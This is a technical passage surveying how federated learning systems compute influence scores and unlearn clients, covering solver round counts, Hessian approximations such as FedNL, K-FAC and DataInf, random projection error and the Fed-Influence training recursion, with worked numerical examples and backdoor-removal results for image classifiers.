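A round of the solver moves as much data as a round of federated averaging, which also sends one vector each way, so the influence calculation and retraining can be compared by counting rounds. Suppose five hospitals trained a model in 300 rounds. Retraining without each hospital in turn takes 1,500 rounds, and the resulting models can be used for any number of queries about the five hospitals. The influence calculation takes 265 rounds per query, so it needs fewer rounds than retraining for up to five queries. Beyond that, retraining needs fewer rounds and also gives the true effect. The influence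 calculation has a clear advantage only when the federation has many clients or needs scores for individual records.

### How many rounds the solver needs

The figure of 265 rounds comes from the standard error bound for conjugate gradient. After J steps, the remaining error is at most

2 · ((√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1))ᴶ

times the initial error, where the condition number κ is the highest curvature divided by the lowest. For κ = 10,000, the fraction is 99/101, and the bound falls below 1% at J = 265. A condition number of 100 needs 27 rounds, and one of a million needs 2,650. The bound covers the worst case, and the solver finishes sooner when most curvatures lie close together.

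Damping is the simplest way to reduce the number of rounds, because it raises the lowest curvature. If the highest curvature is 100 and damping sets the lowest to 0.01, κ is 10,000. Raising the damping to 0.1 reduces κ to about 1,000 and the number of rounds to 84. But damping also changes what the score estimates, so a limit on traffic can affect which quantity the server measures.

The 1% bound measures an error e as √(eᵀHe), which gives the least weight to flat directions. In ordinary distance, the relative error can be √κ times larger, or 100 times in this example. Wang and colleagues found that much of the accuracy of influence scores came from flat directions, so the server should check whether further rounds still change the scores before it stops.

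Zhang and Xiao reduce the number of rounds with a preconditioner, an approximate version of H that is easy to invert. Their master machine builds it by adding a constant δ to the diagonal of its own Hessian. If that Hessian differs from the pooled one by at most δ in any direction, the effective condition number is at most 1 + 2δ/μ, where μ is the lowest curvature. With curvatures from 0.01 to 100, a mismatch of 0.5 reduces the condition number from 10,000 to 101 and the rounds from 265 to 27, but a mismatch of 50 gives no reduction.

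The method suits data centres, where every machine can hold a random sample of the same dataset. For ridge regression in that setting, Zhang and Xiao show that the number of rounds grows with the fourth root of the number of machines and, apart from logarithmic factors, does not depend on the number of records per machine. In a federation, the server would need its own data that resemble the clients' data, and a close match is less likely when the data are non-IID. A poor preconditioner slows the solver but does not change the answer it converges to.

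### When clients drop out

Conjugate gradient assumes that H stays the same from one round to the next. If client 1 disconnects in round 2 of the two-client example and the server uses client 2's reply alone, the new guess is (2.8, −0.8) instead of (3, −1). The server's stored residual is (0.8, 0.8), but the true one is (0, −0.8). Later rounds would start from this incorrect residual, so running more of them does not reliably correct the error.

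When a client is missing, the server can wait for it or start again without it. Starting again gives a consistent answer, but for a Hessian that no longer covers the missing client's records. Even reliable clients cause delays. If each of ten hospitals has a 0.1% chance of missing any given round, the chance that all ten complete 265 rounds without a gap is only 7%. Hospitals can usually resend a reply a few minutes later, but phones often cannot, so a large federation of phones needs a solver that works with whichever clients are available.

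### The noise from sampling clients

The repeated correction used in LiSSA, s ← s − α(Hs − g), tolerates a changing set of clients better because it keeps no residual or search direction from earlier rounds. But it is much slower. With a step size of one over the highest curvature and κ = 10,000, reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 46,000 rounds in the worst case, even if every client replies in every round.

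Sampling also adds noise. In the first worked example, the three clients have curvatures 1, 1 and 4, g = −1, and the true solution is −0.5. If the server picks one client at random each round and uses α = 0.25, the guesses average −0.5 in the long run, but a typical guess is off by 0.22, nearly half the size of the answer. Lowering α to 0.025 cuts the typical error to 0.06, but convergence takes about ten times as many rounds.

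Most research on this problem comes from bilevel optimisation, in which one training problem sits inside another. Tuning a regularisation setting on validation data is an example: each change to the setting changes the trained model. The gradient for the outer problem contains an inverse-Hessian-vector product of the same form as the influence formula. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FedNest*, compute it across clients using the series

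H⁻¹ = (1/L) · [I + (I − H/L) + (I − H/L)² + …],

where L is at least the highest curvature. The server draws a random number j between 0 and J − 1 and starts from the gradient. In each of j rounds, a newly sampled group of clients multiplies the current vector by I − H/L, using their own Hessians in place of H. Finally the server scales the result by J/L.

Because j is random, the estimate is nearly correct on average but varies widely between runs. For one parameter with H = 2, L = 4 and J = 4, the four equally likely estimates of H⁻¹ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their average is 0.47, close to the true value of 0.5, but three of the four are off by a factor of two or more. This variation occurs even when every client takes part.

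The guarantees in *FedNest* show the same pattern. The error of the average estimate is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᴶ/μ, which shrinks exponentially as J grows. The bound on the expected error of a single estimate stays at 2/μ however large J is, which is twice the largest value the inverse Hessian can take in any direction. This is acceptable in bilevel training because errors from many successive steps partly cancel. Errors in an influence score don't cancel this way unless the server repeats the whole calculation and averages the results.

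In one experiment, Tarzanagh and colleagues trained an image classifier in which the relevant Hessian covered only the output layer's 2,010 parameters, so each vector was about 8 KB. Their method handled non-IID data about as well as IID data, while a lighter version that used only each client's own Hessian did worse on the non-IID data. The result supports sharing curvature between clients, but it is little evidence of how much communication and computation larger models would need.

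*Achieving Linear Speedup in Non-IID Federated Bilevel Learning* (2023) points out that the clients in such a scheme all build on one shared vector, so their errors are strongly correlated and averaging removes little of the noise. It instead runs several vectors in parallel, each passing through a different chain of sampled clients. Influence calculations could do the same to get several estimates in the rounds needed for one.

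Another way to save rounds is to let clients take several solver steps between exchanges, as *Communication-Efficient Federated Bilevel Optimization with Local and Global Lower Level Problems* (2023) proposes. Solving Hs = g means minimising a quadratic loss, so clients can train on it as they would on any other loss. But local steps without correction bring back client drift. If the three clients above each run to convergence, they return −1, −1 and −0.25, which average −0.75 instead of the correct −0.5. The server would need to use a method that corrects for drift or limit clients to a few local steps with a small step size.

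### What second-order optimisers can contribute

Newton's method trains a model by repeatedly solving Hs = ∇R, where R is the training loss. The influence equation differs only in its right-hand side, so methods that reduce communication in federated Newton training may also reduce the communication needed to compute influence scores.

In *FedNL* (Safaryan, Islamov and colleagues, 2021), the server builds up a copy of the Hessian during training. Each client keeps an estimate of its own Hessian. In every round, it compresses the difference between its current Hessian and that estimate, and sends the result with its gradient. The client and the server then both add the compressed difference to their copies. One form of compression keeps only the strongest direction of the difference, which takes about as much traffic as a gradient. Safaryan and colleagues prove that, near the optimum, the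 estimates converge to the Hessian at the final parameters.

This is the matrix that the influence formula requires. After training with FedNL, a server could solve for any number of queries by itself and contact clients only to send them each s. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the Hessian takes 400 MB, an ordinary server can invert it, and each compressed difference is about 40 KB. For a million parameters, every client and the server would have to store 4 TB. The compression works best when a few directions account for most of the curvature. If each correction covers one direction, a matrix with 10,000 independent directions needs at least 10,000 corrections.

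In SHED, another method that Sen and colleagues survey, each client computes the eigenvectors of its Hessian and first sends those along which its loss curves most steeply. In later rounds it sends flatter ones, until the server has the full matrix. Ten eigenvectors for a million-parameter model take 40 MB. This order works better for training than for influence scores, which depend heavily on the flat directions that arrive last. Clients also have to compute and store their full Hessians, so SHED has the same limit on model size as FedNL.

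In *FedNew* (Elgabli, Ben Issaid and colleagues, 2022), each client solves an equation with its own Hessian, plus a penalty for differing from the clients' last average. It sends the server only the solution, not its Hessian or gradient, and the server averages the solutions. Each client also keeps a running correction that records how far its solutions have differed from the average, which removes the bias that comes from simply averaging local solutions. This procedure, called the alternating direction method of multipliers, would also work for a query. For the three clients with curvatures 1, 1 and 4, and a penalty weight of 2, the successive averages are −0.28, −0.42, −0.48 and −0.51, approaching the true −0.5.

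FedNew reduces traffic by taking only one of these steps each time the model changes, which spreads the solve over the whole of training. A query about a finished model has no later training rounds to use, so the server must repeat the step until the answer converges. Zhang and Xiao note that the number of rounds required also grows with √κ at best, so this method has no clear advantage over conjugate gradient for a single query. Each client must also solve a full system of equations in every round, whereas conjugate gradient requires only one Hessian-vector product.

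### The same cost in federated unlearning

Federated unlearning removes the effect of a client or record from a trained model, ideally with much less work than retraining. Many of its methods rely on a Newton step, so researchers in this field have faced the same communication overhead.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, replace the neural network with a linear approximation around a pretrained model and train it with a squared-error loss. The loss is then quadratic in the parameters, so a single Newton step removes a client exactly. But they observe that the solver for this step takes many iterations, and that each iteration, if computed exactly, needs a round of communication with all the remaining clients.

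Their method, FedRemoval, avoids these rounds by computing the Hessian on the server's own data. It takes the right-hand side of the linear system from the clients' last gradients, which the server already has from training. Removal therefore needs no further communication, and each pass of the solver takes about a seventh of the computation.

Substituting the server's Hessian for the clients' introduces an error that depends on how well the server's data match the clients'. One term in the error bound is 4‖ΔG‖²/μ², where ΔG is the difference between the two Hessians and μ is the lowest curvature on the server's data. With the earlier mismatch of 0.5 and μ = 0.01, this term is 10,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Using a Hessian with the same mismatch as a preconditioner would give the correct answer after about 27 rounds. The server's Hessian is therefore safer as a preconditioner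 than as a substitute if clients are still reachable.

FedRemoval did well in a backdoor test despite the loose bound. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor through one client, so that images with a certain patch received the wrong label, and then removed that client. On three image datasets with large pretrained models, accuracy stayed around 90% or higher, and the patch worked no more often than chance, close to the result of retraining. The test shows that the method removed one strong, deliberate effect. The analysis of FedRemoval assumes that clients draw their data from the same distribution, the case where a substitute Hessian is most accurate.

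Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning*, argue that completely erasing a record requires all data holders to retrain. They speed up the retraining by roughly estimating the curvature along each parameter separately. On CelebA, a large dataset of faces, their method was 9.1 times as fast as ordinary retraining, with an accuracy loss of about 0.002.

### Unlearning without a server

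Without a server, the departing client has to gather the curvature itself. In *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it collects the Hessians of all the other clients, computes a Newton-style correction, adds random noise, and sends the result through the network. Every other client then applies 1/N of the correction, where N here is the number of clients.

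The equal weights are accurate only once repeated averaging has spread each client's contribution evenly. On a ring of ten clients, where each client gives a weight of ⅓ to itself and to each neighbour, the weights are within 1% of equal after 39 rounds. Updates from the last few rounds have not yet spread evenly, so the correction removes too much of them from distant clients and too little from nearby ones.

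The noise makes the removal certified: the distribution of the corrected models must be nearly indistinguishable from that of retrained ones, in the same (ε, δ) sense as differential privacy. The amount of noise required is proportional to

(share of records deleted)² / (ε · μ³),

so halving the lowest curvature μ means adding eight times as much noise. The proof also requires a strictly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

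Collecting full Hessians is impractical for all but small models. ResNet-18, an image network that Wu and colleagues tested, has about 11 million parameters, so each client would have to send a Hessian of around 500 TB. They therefore propose approximating the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients, and report that this reduces storage to the size of the model.

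Wu and colleagues report time savings of up to 97% over retraining, but how closely the accuracy matches that of retraining depends on the model. They connected ten clients in a ring and deleted a tenth of each client's records. Each client then corrected for its own deletions using only its own curvature. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, accuracy was 86.6%, against 86.3% after retraining. For ResNet-18, it was 55.3% against 59.0%, and 45.1% against 51.7% on non-IID data.

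Another of their results suggests that some of the deleted data's influence remained. When they deleted every example of one digit, retraining reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to 77.7%, as expected for a model trained without that digit. The corrected model scored 84.0%, so it probably still classified many examples of the deleted digit correctly.

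## Cheaper substitutes for the shared Hessian

Computing an influence score with the pooled Hessian can take hundreds of rounds, so many methods replace the Hessian with a matrix that the server can obtain in one or two rounds. Fu and colleagues describe all of these estimators as the influence formula with a different matrix M in place of the inverse Hessian. The choice of M determines how much data clients send, whether secure aggregation can sum their messages, and how much the score differs from the one given by the original formula.

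### Solving with each client's own Hessian

In the simplest shortcut, which takes one round, the server averages solutions that the clients compute with their own Hessians. As the previous section showed, the result differs from the pooled solution, and the gap can be large. With two clients whose curvatures are 1 and 9, the pooled curvature is 5 and its inverse is 0.2. The clients' own inverses are 1 and 0.11, which average about 0.56, nearly three times the pooled value. When all curvatures are positive, this error never makes a record's influence on its own loss too small, but it can make the record's influence on another example too large or too small.

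With more than one parameter, a client's own solution can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose both clients' Hessians are diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01 for client 1 and 0.01 and 1 for client 2, and the query gradient is (1, 1).

| Hessian used | Solution s |
|---|---|
| Client 1's | (1, 100) |
| Client 2's | (100, 1) |
| Each client's own, then averaged | (50.5, 50.5) |
| Pooled | (1.98, 1.98) |

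If client 1 scored its records with its own solution, the scores would depend almost entirely on the second parameter, which its data barely constrain. Averaging the two clients' solutions gives the right direction here only because the clients mirror each other, and the averaged vector is still about 25 times too long.

Non-IID data make the error worse. If a hospital never treats a certain disease, its loss has almost no curvature along the parameters that recognise the disease, so its inverse Hessian is very large in those directions and dominates the average of the inverses. The pooled Hessian avoids this because it gets its curvature there from the hospitals that do treat the disease. If every client held a large random sample of the same data, their Hessians would be nearly equal, and averaging the inverses would give nearly the same result as inverting the pooled Hessian.

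Damping reduces the error. In the example, adding λ = 0.1 to each diagonal entry cuts the overestimate from a factor of 25 to a factor of 3, and adding λ = 1 cuts it to 12%. But at λ = 1 the damping makes up two-thirds of the pooled curvature, so the score depends much less on the clients' data.

Ishii, Niwa and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in training. When clients take Newton steps with their own Hessians and the server averages the resulting models, the update corrects each gradient with one client's Hessian instead of the pooled Hessian. LocalNewton works this way, and in their image classification tests its accuracy fell considerably as the clients' data became more uneven. Their method, FedPM, multiplies each client's model by that client's Hessian before averaging, then multiplies the average by the inverse of the pooled Hessian. This does not help with an influence query,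 because multiplying a client's solution by its own Hessian just gives back the query gradient.

In *FedMIX-P* (2026), each client uses a weighted average of a shared correction matrix and its own. This may suit training, but record scores computed this way would not be comparable between clients, because each client would use a different matrix.

### Deleting a client with local curvature

*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-KCU, a federated unlearning method that uses local curvature. A client computes the gradient on the records it wants deleted, takes ten conjugate gradient steps with its own damped Hessian, and sends the server one vector. The paper's theory uses the pooled Hessian instead.

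In the earlier example with two clients, the model is at 8 and should move to 10 when client 1 leaves. The ordinary influence formula gives 9.6. Using client 1's own curvature, without damping or other limits, gives 12. The paper also prints the update with a minus sign, which would move the model to 4. That sign is correct for adding data but not for deleting it. The code used in the experiments may differ.

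HF-KCU also caps the norm of the client's update at 1% of the parameter vector's norm, and the server then multiplies the update by the client's share of the data. Deleting a client with a tenth of the data can therefore move the parameter vector by at most about 0.1% of its norm.

In the main experiment, ten clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and one of them left. HF-KCU was 47.75 times as fast as retraining, and its model had an accuracy of 71.16%. The abstract gives the retrained model's accuracy as 71.76%, but the paper's results table lists 71.76% for the original model and 70.79% for the retrained one. If the table is right, the original model's accuracy was already within one percentage point of the retrained model's, so accuracy is a weak test of whether HF-KCU removed the departed client's influence.

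A backdoor test is more informative. One of ten clients trained the model to assign images with a certain trigger to a chosen class, and the attack worked 84.35% of the time. HF-KCU reduced this rate to 71.37% in about four seconds, while retraining reduced it to 9.64% in 31 minutes. HF-KCU achieved about a sixth of retraining's reduction. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest using it as a first response, followed by retraining.

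The results do not show how much of the shortfall comes from local curvature and how much from the limit on the update. The communication needed to use the pooled Hessian would have been manageable, though. For the small network of about 189,000 parameters, ten rounds of distributed conjugate gradient would transfer about 15 MB per client, half as much as the 20 rounds of retraining.

### Curvature from gradients

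The Fisher information matrix approximates the Hessian using only gradients and has no negative curvature. Each record contributes the products of every pair of its gradient entries, averaged over the labels that the model itself would predict. Jhunjhunwala, Wang and Joshi (2024) note in *FedFisher* that, for common losses, the matrix equals the Hessian when the model fits its training data perfectly.

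The empirical Fisher, a version that takes less computation, uses the records' actual labels, which can change the result. In the first worked example, the Fisher matrix is 2, the same as the Hessian. The records' gradients are 2, 1 and −3, so the empirical Fisher is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.67, and using it would shrink the influence scores to less than half their correct size.

Both matrices are averages over records, so the server can add up the clients' versions, but each is as large as the Hessian. One variant of FedFisher keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per parameter and works with secure aggregation. The diagonal omits interactions between parameters, which can reverse the sign of a score. In the previous section's example, the pooled Hessian has rows (2, 2) and (2, 6), and the solution for g = (4, 0) is (3, −1). The diagonal alone gives (2, 0). With the diagonal, a record with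 gradient (1, 4) scores −2 and looks helpful, but its correct score is 1, which means it is harmful.

*DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) approximates the Fisher matrix without extra communication. The server keeps a running average of the noisy gradients it already receives in differentially private training and takes the outer product of that average with itself. In the paper's tests, training reached 95% of the baseline's final accuracy in about a fifth of the rounds. The same matrix would be a poor choice for influence scores, because the pooled gradient is close to zero once training has converged. In the worked example, the gradients average exactly zero, so the estimated curvature would also be zero.

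### Which Kronecker factors can be added up

K-FAC keeps more of the curvature than a diagonal approximation does. For each layer, it uses two matrices: A, the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and E, the average of eeᵀ over the gradients e at its outputs. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ E, replaces each entry of A with that entry multiplied by E. This product approximates the layer's block of the Fisher matrix. Without damping, its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ E⁻¹, so the server doesn't have to form or invert the large matrix.

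The table gives the sizes for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights.

| What each client sends | Size | What the approximation ignores within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 1,126 TB | Nothing |
| Diagonal | 67 MB | Interactions between weights |
| A only | 67 MB | Differences in curvature between outputs |
| A and E | 134 MB | Any relationship between inputs and output gradients |
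| A and E, then EK-FAC's corrections | 201 MB | Interactions between EK-FAC's directions |

For this layer, sending both factors takes as much traffic as one round of conjugate gradient. For whole models, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues say the size of the factors is usually less than ten times the number of parameters.

The server can add up the clients' A matrices and E matrices separately, with or without secure aggregation. This gives exactly the K-FAC matrix that a central developer would compute from the pooled data. It does not give the average of the clients' own K-FAC matrices, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. FedFisher needs the average of the clients' matrices, so its server must receive each client's factors individually.

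The two can differ widely on non-IID data. Suppose that A and E are single numbers and that inputs and output gradients are unrelated within each client, as K-FAC assumes.

| Client 1 (A, E) | Client 2 (A, E) | Average of the clients' products | Product of the averaged factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 9, 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 1, 1 | 9, 9 | 41 | 25 |

The average of the products is the correct curvature. Adding up the factors first gives 25 in both cases, because K-FAC's assumption fails across the pooled data even though it holds for each client. Keeping each client's factors separate avoids this error, and the server can still run conjugate gradient on the resulting sum without contacting the clients, but the server then receives statistics about each client's data.

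EK-FAC's extra step, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also uses, can correct the pooled factors while keeping secure aggregation. In a federation this would take two rounds. In the first, the clients send their factors, and the server adds them up and returns the directions. In the second, each client sends its average squared gradient along every direction, and these averages can be added up exactly. This gives the correct values in the table's two cases, 9 and 41. For the large layer, the exchange transfers 335 MB per client, as much as two and a half rounds of conjugate gradient, and the server can reuse the result for every query about that model.

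EK-FAC still loses some accuracy. Hong and colleagues traced most of the loss to the Kronecker factorisation within layers, rather than to ignoring interactions between layers.

Pooling the factors also helps clients that have little data. If a client has 100 records and each provides one input to the layer, its A matrix covers at most 100 of the 4,096 input directions. *Taming the Instability* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) uses K-FAC on each client separately and identifies two ways it fails. Small batches leave many directions with no measured curvature, so noise along them can produce huge updates. On non-IID data, a client's curvature may also be much lower than the pooled curvature, which makes its steps too long. The paper's method, FedRCO, limits any update larger than about ten times the recent average. Above about 1,000 times the average, the client discards its curvature estimates and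 restarts from the shared model. These safeguards can rescue a training run because it can recover in later steps, but an influence calculation has no later steps.

For neural networks, FedPM uses only the input factor A, which the server averages across clients. Ishii and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 split very unevenly among ten clients. It reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for federated averaging and 58.2% for SCAFFOLD. FedNL and FedNew were too slow to include. The results suggest that pooled factors remain useful when clients' data differ, but the experiment measured the trained model's accuracy, not the accuracy of influence scores.

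### Restricting the calculation to an adapter

Limiting the calculation to a low-rank adapter makes every matrix in it smaller. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, use this to avoid an iterative solver. They start from the empirical Fisher matrix with damping, but invert each record's contribution separately and average the inverses. This is the same swap as averaging the clients' own inverses, as if every record were a client. The solution for a layer is then

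s = (1/λ) · [g − (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵀ∇ᵢ / (λ + ‖∇ᵢ‖²)) ∇ᵢ],

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient of record i.

Kwon and colleagues worked with centralized data, but the formula suits a federation well because it sums over records. The server can send g to the clients, receive one vector from each, and add the vectors under secure aggregation. For the adapter with 4.2 million parameters in the previous section, this transfers 34 MB per client per query, compared with 8.9 GB for 265 rounds of conjugate gradient.

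DataInf can make only a limited correction for curvature. If the records' gradients are spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, it reduces g by at most 10% along each of them, however high the curvature is. An exact solution would reduce g much more along the directions with higher curvature. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for adapters.

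On one dataset, DataInf's influence scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores for rank-1 adapters on RoBERTa, a language model. Ignoring curvature gave 0.50, and LiSSA with ten steps gave 0.45. The correlation generally fell at higher ranks. On another dataset, DataInf scored 4,500 records in 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took over three hours.

DataInf was sometimes better than the exact scores at finding mislabelled records, so success at that task does not show that a method approximates influence well.

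Federated clients may also choose adapters of different ranks, as in *RBLA+* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A rank-4 adapter has half as many parameters as a rank-8 one, so the server can't simply add the clients' gradients or curvature matrices. It could ask all clients to compute gradients for one final adapter, but those that chose a low rank may lack the memory for a larger one.

### Compressing gradients with random projections

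Random projection multiplies a gradient with p entries by a random matrix P with m rows, reducing it to m numbers. In a federation, the server can send a random seed from which every client generates the same P.

1. Each client computes the gradients of its records, multiplies them by P and stores the results.
2. The server multiplies the query gradient by P.
3. The server solves for the influence scores with the compressed gradients in place of the full ones, using the clients' replies to compute products with the pooled, compressed Fisher matrix.
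4. The server sends the compressed solution to the clients, which use it to score their records.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) compresses gradients of GPT-2 to 196,608 numbers for two of the methods it tests. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, this reduces each vector from 496 MB to 0.79 MB. The total traffic per client for 265 rounds of conjugate gradient falls from 263 GB to about 417 MB. Sending the compressed Fisher matrix itself would take 155 GB, so the server should still use an iterative solver at this size. Compressing gradients to m = 4,096 numbers would reduce the matrix to 67 MB, which each client could send once.

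A projection matrix can be too large to store even when its output is small. *Traceprop* (2026) puts the matrix's size at tens of gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. To avoid this, it compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients separately. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two small matrices that reduce each side to 64 numbers take about 2 MB together, while a single matrix with the same output size would take 275 GB.

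The server can add up clients' compressed gradients only if every client uses the same projection. *FedMPDD* (Rostami and Kia, 2025) instead lets each client choose new random directions in every training round. The client sends its gradient's component along each direction and the random seed, from which the server reconstructs an approximate gradient. For ResNet-18, this reduces a 42 MB upload to kilobytes. With only one direction, however, the reconstructed gradient is typically √p times too long, which is over 3,000 times for this network, so the method averages over many directions.

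*Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) uses a related method to compress the directions that each client's layer inputs span. The server receives only the sum through secure aggregation, and traffic falls from 366.9 MB to 16.1 MB per client per task.

### The error that projection adds

Even before any correction for curvature, projecting gradients to m dimensions adds random error to their dot product. The typical error is about 1/√m of the product of their lengths, which is 0.2% for m = 196,608 and 1.6% for m = 4,096. Gradients in large models can be nearly perpendicular, so their true dot product may be no larger than this error.

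Inverting the compressed matrix can amplify the error. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that the usual justification for random projection covers only distances between vectors, not inverses. They prove that without damping, m must be at least the rank of the Fisher matrix, which for a large model is often close to the number of training records. With damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension,

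Σⱼ hⱼ / (hⱼ + λ),

where the h's are the curvatures along the matrix's main directions. Directions with curvature far above λ count as nearly one each, and those far below it count for almost nothing.

Suppose 100 directions have curvature 1 and 9,900 have curvature 0.001. The rank is 10,000, but the effective dimension is about 1,000 at damping λ = 0.01 and 190 at λ = 0.1. Hu and colleagues found in experiments that 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough, which here means 1,900 to 19,000 numbers per gradient at λ = 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many numbers, or up to 16 times as many when the two sides of each layer are compressed separately.

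This guarantee covers only the gap between the compressed score and the damped one. Heavier damping makes that gap smaller but can move the damped score further from the effect of retraining. When Hu and colleagues compared scores with retrained models, an intermediate amount of damping usually worked best.

The error bound also scales with how strongly the record and the query each influence their own loss, not with the score between them, so small scores can have the wrong sign. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) similarly finds that the random projection used in TRAK, a popular method, can add considerable error, and that with too few projections TRAK may fail to identify influential records.

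Projection causes an additional error in the scores for queries unlike any of the training data. Part of such a query's gradient may lie outside the span of the training gradients. With the uncompressed Fisher matrix, that part has no effect on the score. Projection mixes it with the other directions, which adds noise to the score. This noise shrinks as m grows but can be large when damping is low. A hospital that asks about an unusual patient could therefore get a less reliable answer than one that asks about a typical case.

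## Estimating client influence round by round during training

The influence formula and its substitutes use derivatives of the loss at the final parameters. A server can instead estimate a client's influence during training from the updates it receives each round. This does not require the server to invert a Hessian, or training to end at the pooled minimum, which federated averaging often misses.

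### The Fed-Influence recursion

Xue and colleagues call their version Fed-Influence. For a client c, let dₜ be the model that training would have produced by round t without c, minus the actual model θₜ. Removing c takes its result out of the average in round t and makes the other clients start the round from θₜ₋₁ + dₜ₋₁ instead of θₜ₋₁.

The first effect is the one-round difference given earlier, which the server can compute exactly:

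aₜ = (n_c / (N − n_c)) · (θₜ − θₜ⁽ᶜ⁾).

If c did not take part in the round, aₜ is zero.

The second effect needs an approximation. A local step on client k turns θ into θ − η∇Lₖ(θ). If the starting point shifts by a small vector d, the result shifts by about (I − ηHₖ)d, where Hₖ is the client's Hessian at that point. After m local steps, the shift is Pₖd, where Pₖ is the product of the m factors I − ηHₖ, each with the Hessian at its own step. Averaging over the other participants gives the recursion

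dₜ ≈ Mₜdₜ₋₁ + aₜ, with Mₜ = Σₖ (nₖ / (N − n_c)) Pₖ,

where the sum leaves out c. It starts from d₀ = 0, because the initial model does not depend on any client. To estimate the effect on a query, the server compares the query's loss at θₜ + dₜ with its loss at θₜ, so one stored vector per client serves every query about the current model.

The earlier example had two equal clients, with curvatures 1 and 4 and minima at 0 and 10. Suppose client 1 leaves, the learning rate is 0.1, and each client takes one local step per round. Only client 2 remains, so M = 1 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.6.

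| Round | Actual model | Model without client 1 | Carried over, 0.6 · dₜ₋₁ | Left out of this round, aₜ | dₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.625 | 7.84 | 1.74 | 1.475 | 3.215 |
| After many rounds | 8 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The recursion is exact here because the losses are quadratic. It stays exact with more local steps, even though federated averaging then ends at a point other than the pooled minimum. With ten local steps, the recursion gives the true move of 3.96, while the influence formula gave 1.21 and the Newton step gave 1.51.

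The product of I − ηH factors also appears in central training, where Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) use it in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* to estimate the effect of removing one record from one training step. In their analysis, a record's influence fades faster when later steps use similar records. Two clients with identical data can therefore influence the final model differently if the server picked them in different rounds. Ordinary influence functions cannot detect this difference. In training without a server, Zhu and colleagues use the same factor to follow an update from node to node.

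### When the error grows

Each round adds a new approximation error, and the next round multiplies the old error by M. Let h_min and h_max be the lowest and highest curvatures of the clients' losses, α the larger of |1 − ηh_min| and |1 − ηh_max|, and γ = αᵐ. Xue and colleagues prove that the error in dₜ is at most

(1 − γᵗ) / (1 − γ) · o(C),

where C is an upper limit on the length of the true dₜ, and o(C) is a term that becomes negligible compared with C as C shrinks. When γ = 1, the fraction equals t. The last column below shows how large the fraction gets after 500 rounds.

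| Case | When it occurs | Growth of the bound | Example after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ < 1 | All curvatures are positive and η < 2/h_max | Levels off | 10, for γ = 0.9 |
| γ = 1 | Typically, a convex loss that is flat in some direction | Linear | 500 |
| γ > 1 | The loss curves downwards somewhere, or η > 2/h_max | Exponential | About 800 billion, for γ = 1.05 |

Neural networks usually fall in the exponential case, and even slight negative curvature can produce it. With a learning rate of 0.03 and two local steps, a curvature of −0.82 gives γ = 1.05.

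Xue and colleagues saw this growth after removing the activation functions from a convolutional network. The estimated effect on one layer rose sharply around round 125 and reached the order of 10¹¹ by round 200. They attribute this to a learning rate that was too high for a convex loss. But the loss of a stack of linear layers is not convex in the weights, so negative curvature may have contributed.

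A decaying learning rate can limit the growth. Wang, Song and colleagues prove a bound for non-convex losses that does not depend on the number of training steps, provided the learning rate decays and its maximum is lower for longer runs. Such a schedule can keep the total size of the steps fixed, which limits how much negative curvature can amplify a difference.

Xue and colleagues instead drop the carried-over term where it makes the estimate unstable. Without that term, the estimate is aₜ, and its error is at most γC + o(C) in any round. This bound is weak, because when γ is above 1 it exceeds C, which is roughly the error the server could make by guessing that no client has any influence. The bound rules out errors that grow without limit, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate.

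Dropping the carried-over term everywhere would also give every absent client a score of zero. Xue and colleagues therefore run the recursion separately for each layer, ignoring curvature between layers. The first time multiplying by M makes a layer's vector longer, they drop the term for that layer in all later rounds. In the network without activation functions, they had to do this only for the first fully connected layer. For non-IID data, they recommend checking each client's contribution to M separately.

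The shortcut's accuracy depends on the amount of local training. In the two-client example with one local step, aₜ alone eventually gives 0.8, while the true move is 2. With ten local steps, it gives 3.93, close to the true 3.96, because client 2 trains long enough to erase nearly all of the difference in its starting point. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses only this one-round effect to choose clients, checking whether leaving out an update raises the loss on the server's own test examples.

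### What "linear" overhead means

The recursion needs products with the clients' Hessians, but the vector d is on the server. In Fed-Influence, each client picks Nₛ records at random in every local step and uploads their gradients g. The server then uses these in place of the Hessian, repeating

d ← d − (η/Nₛ) Σ g(gᵀd)

once per local step. This is the empirical Fisher approximation, which has no negative curvature. The approximate recursion can therefore grow only along steep directions, where the learning rate is too high, and it misses any real growth that negative curvature causes.

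Xue and colleagues compare their method's overhead per round with that of two simpler designs. Here K is the number of clients, n is the number of records each client holds, and p is the number of parameters.
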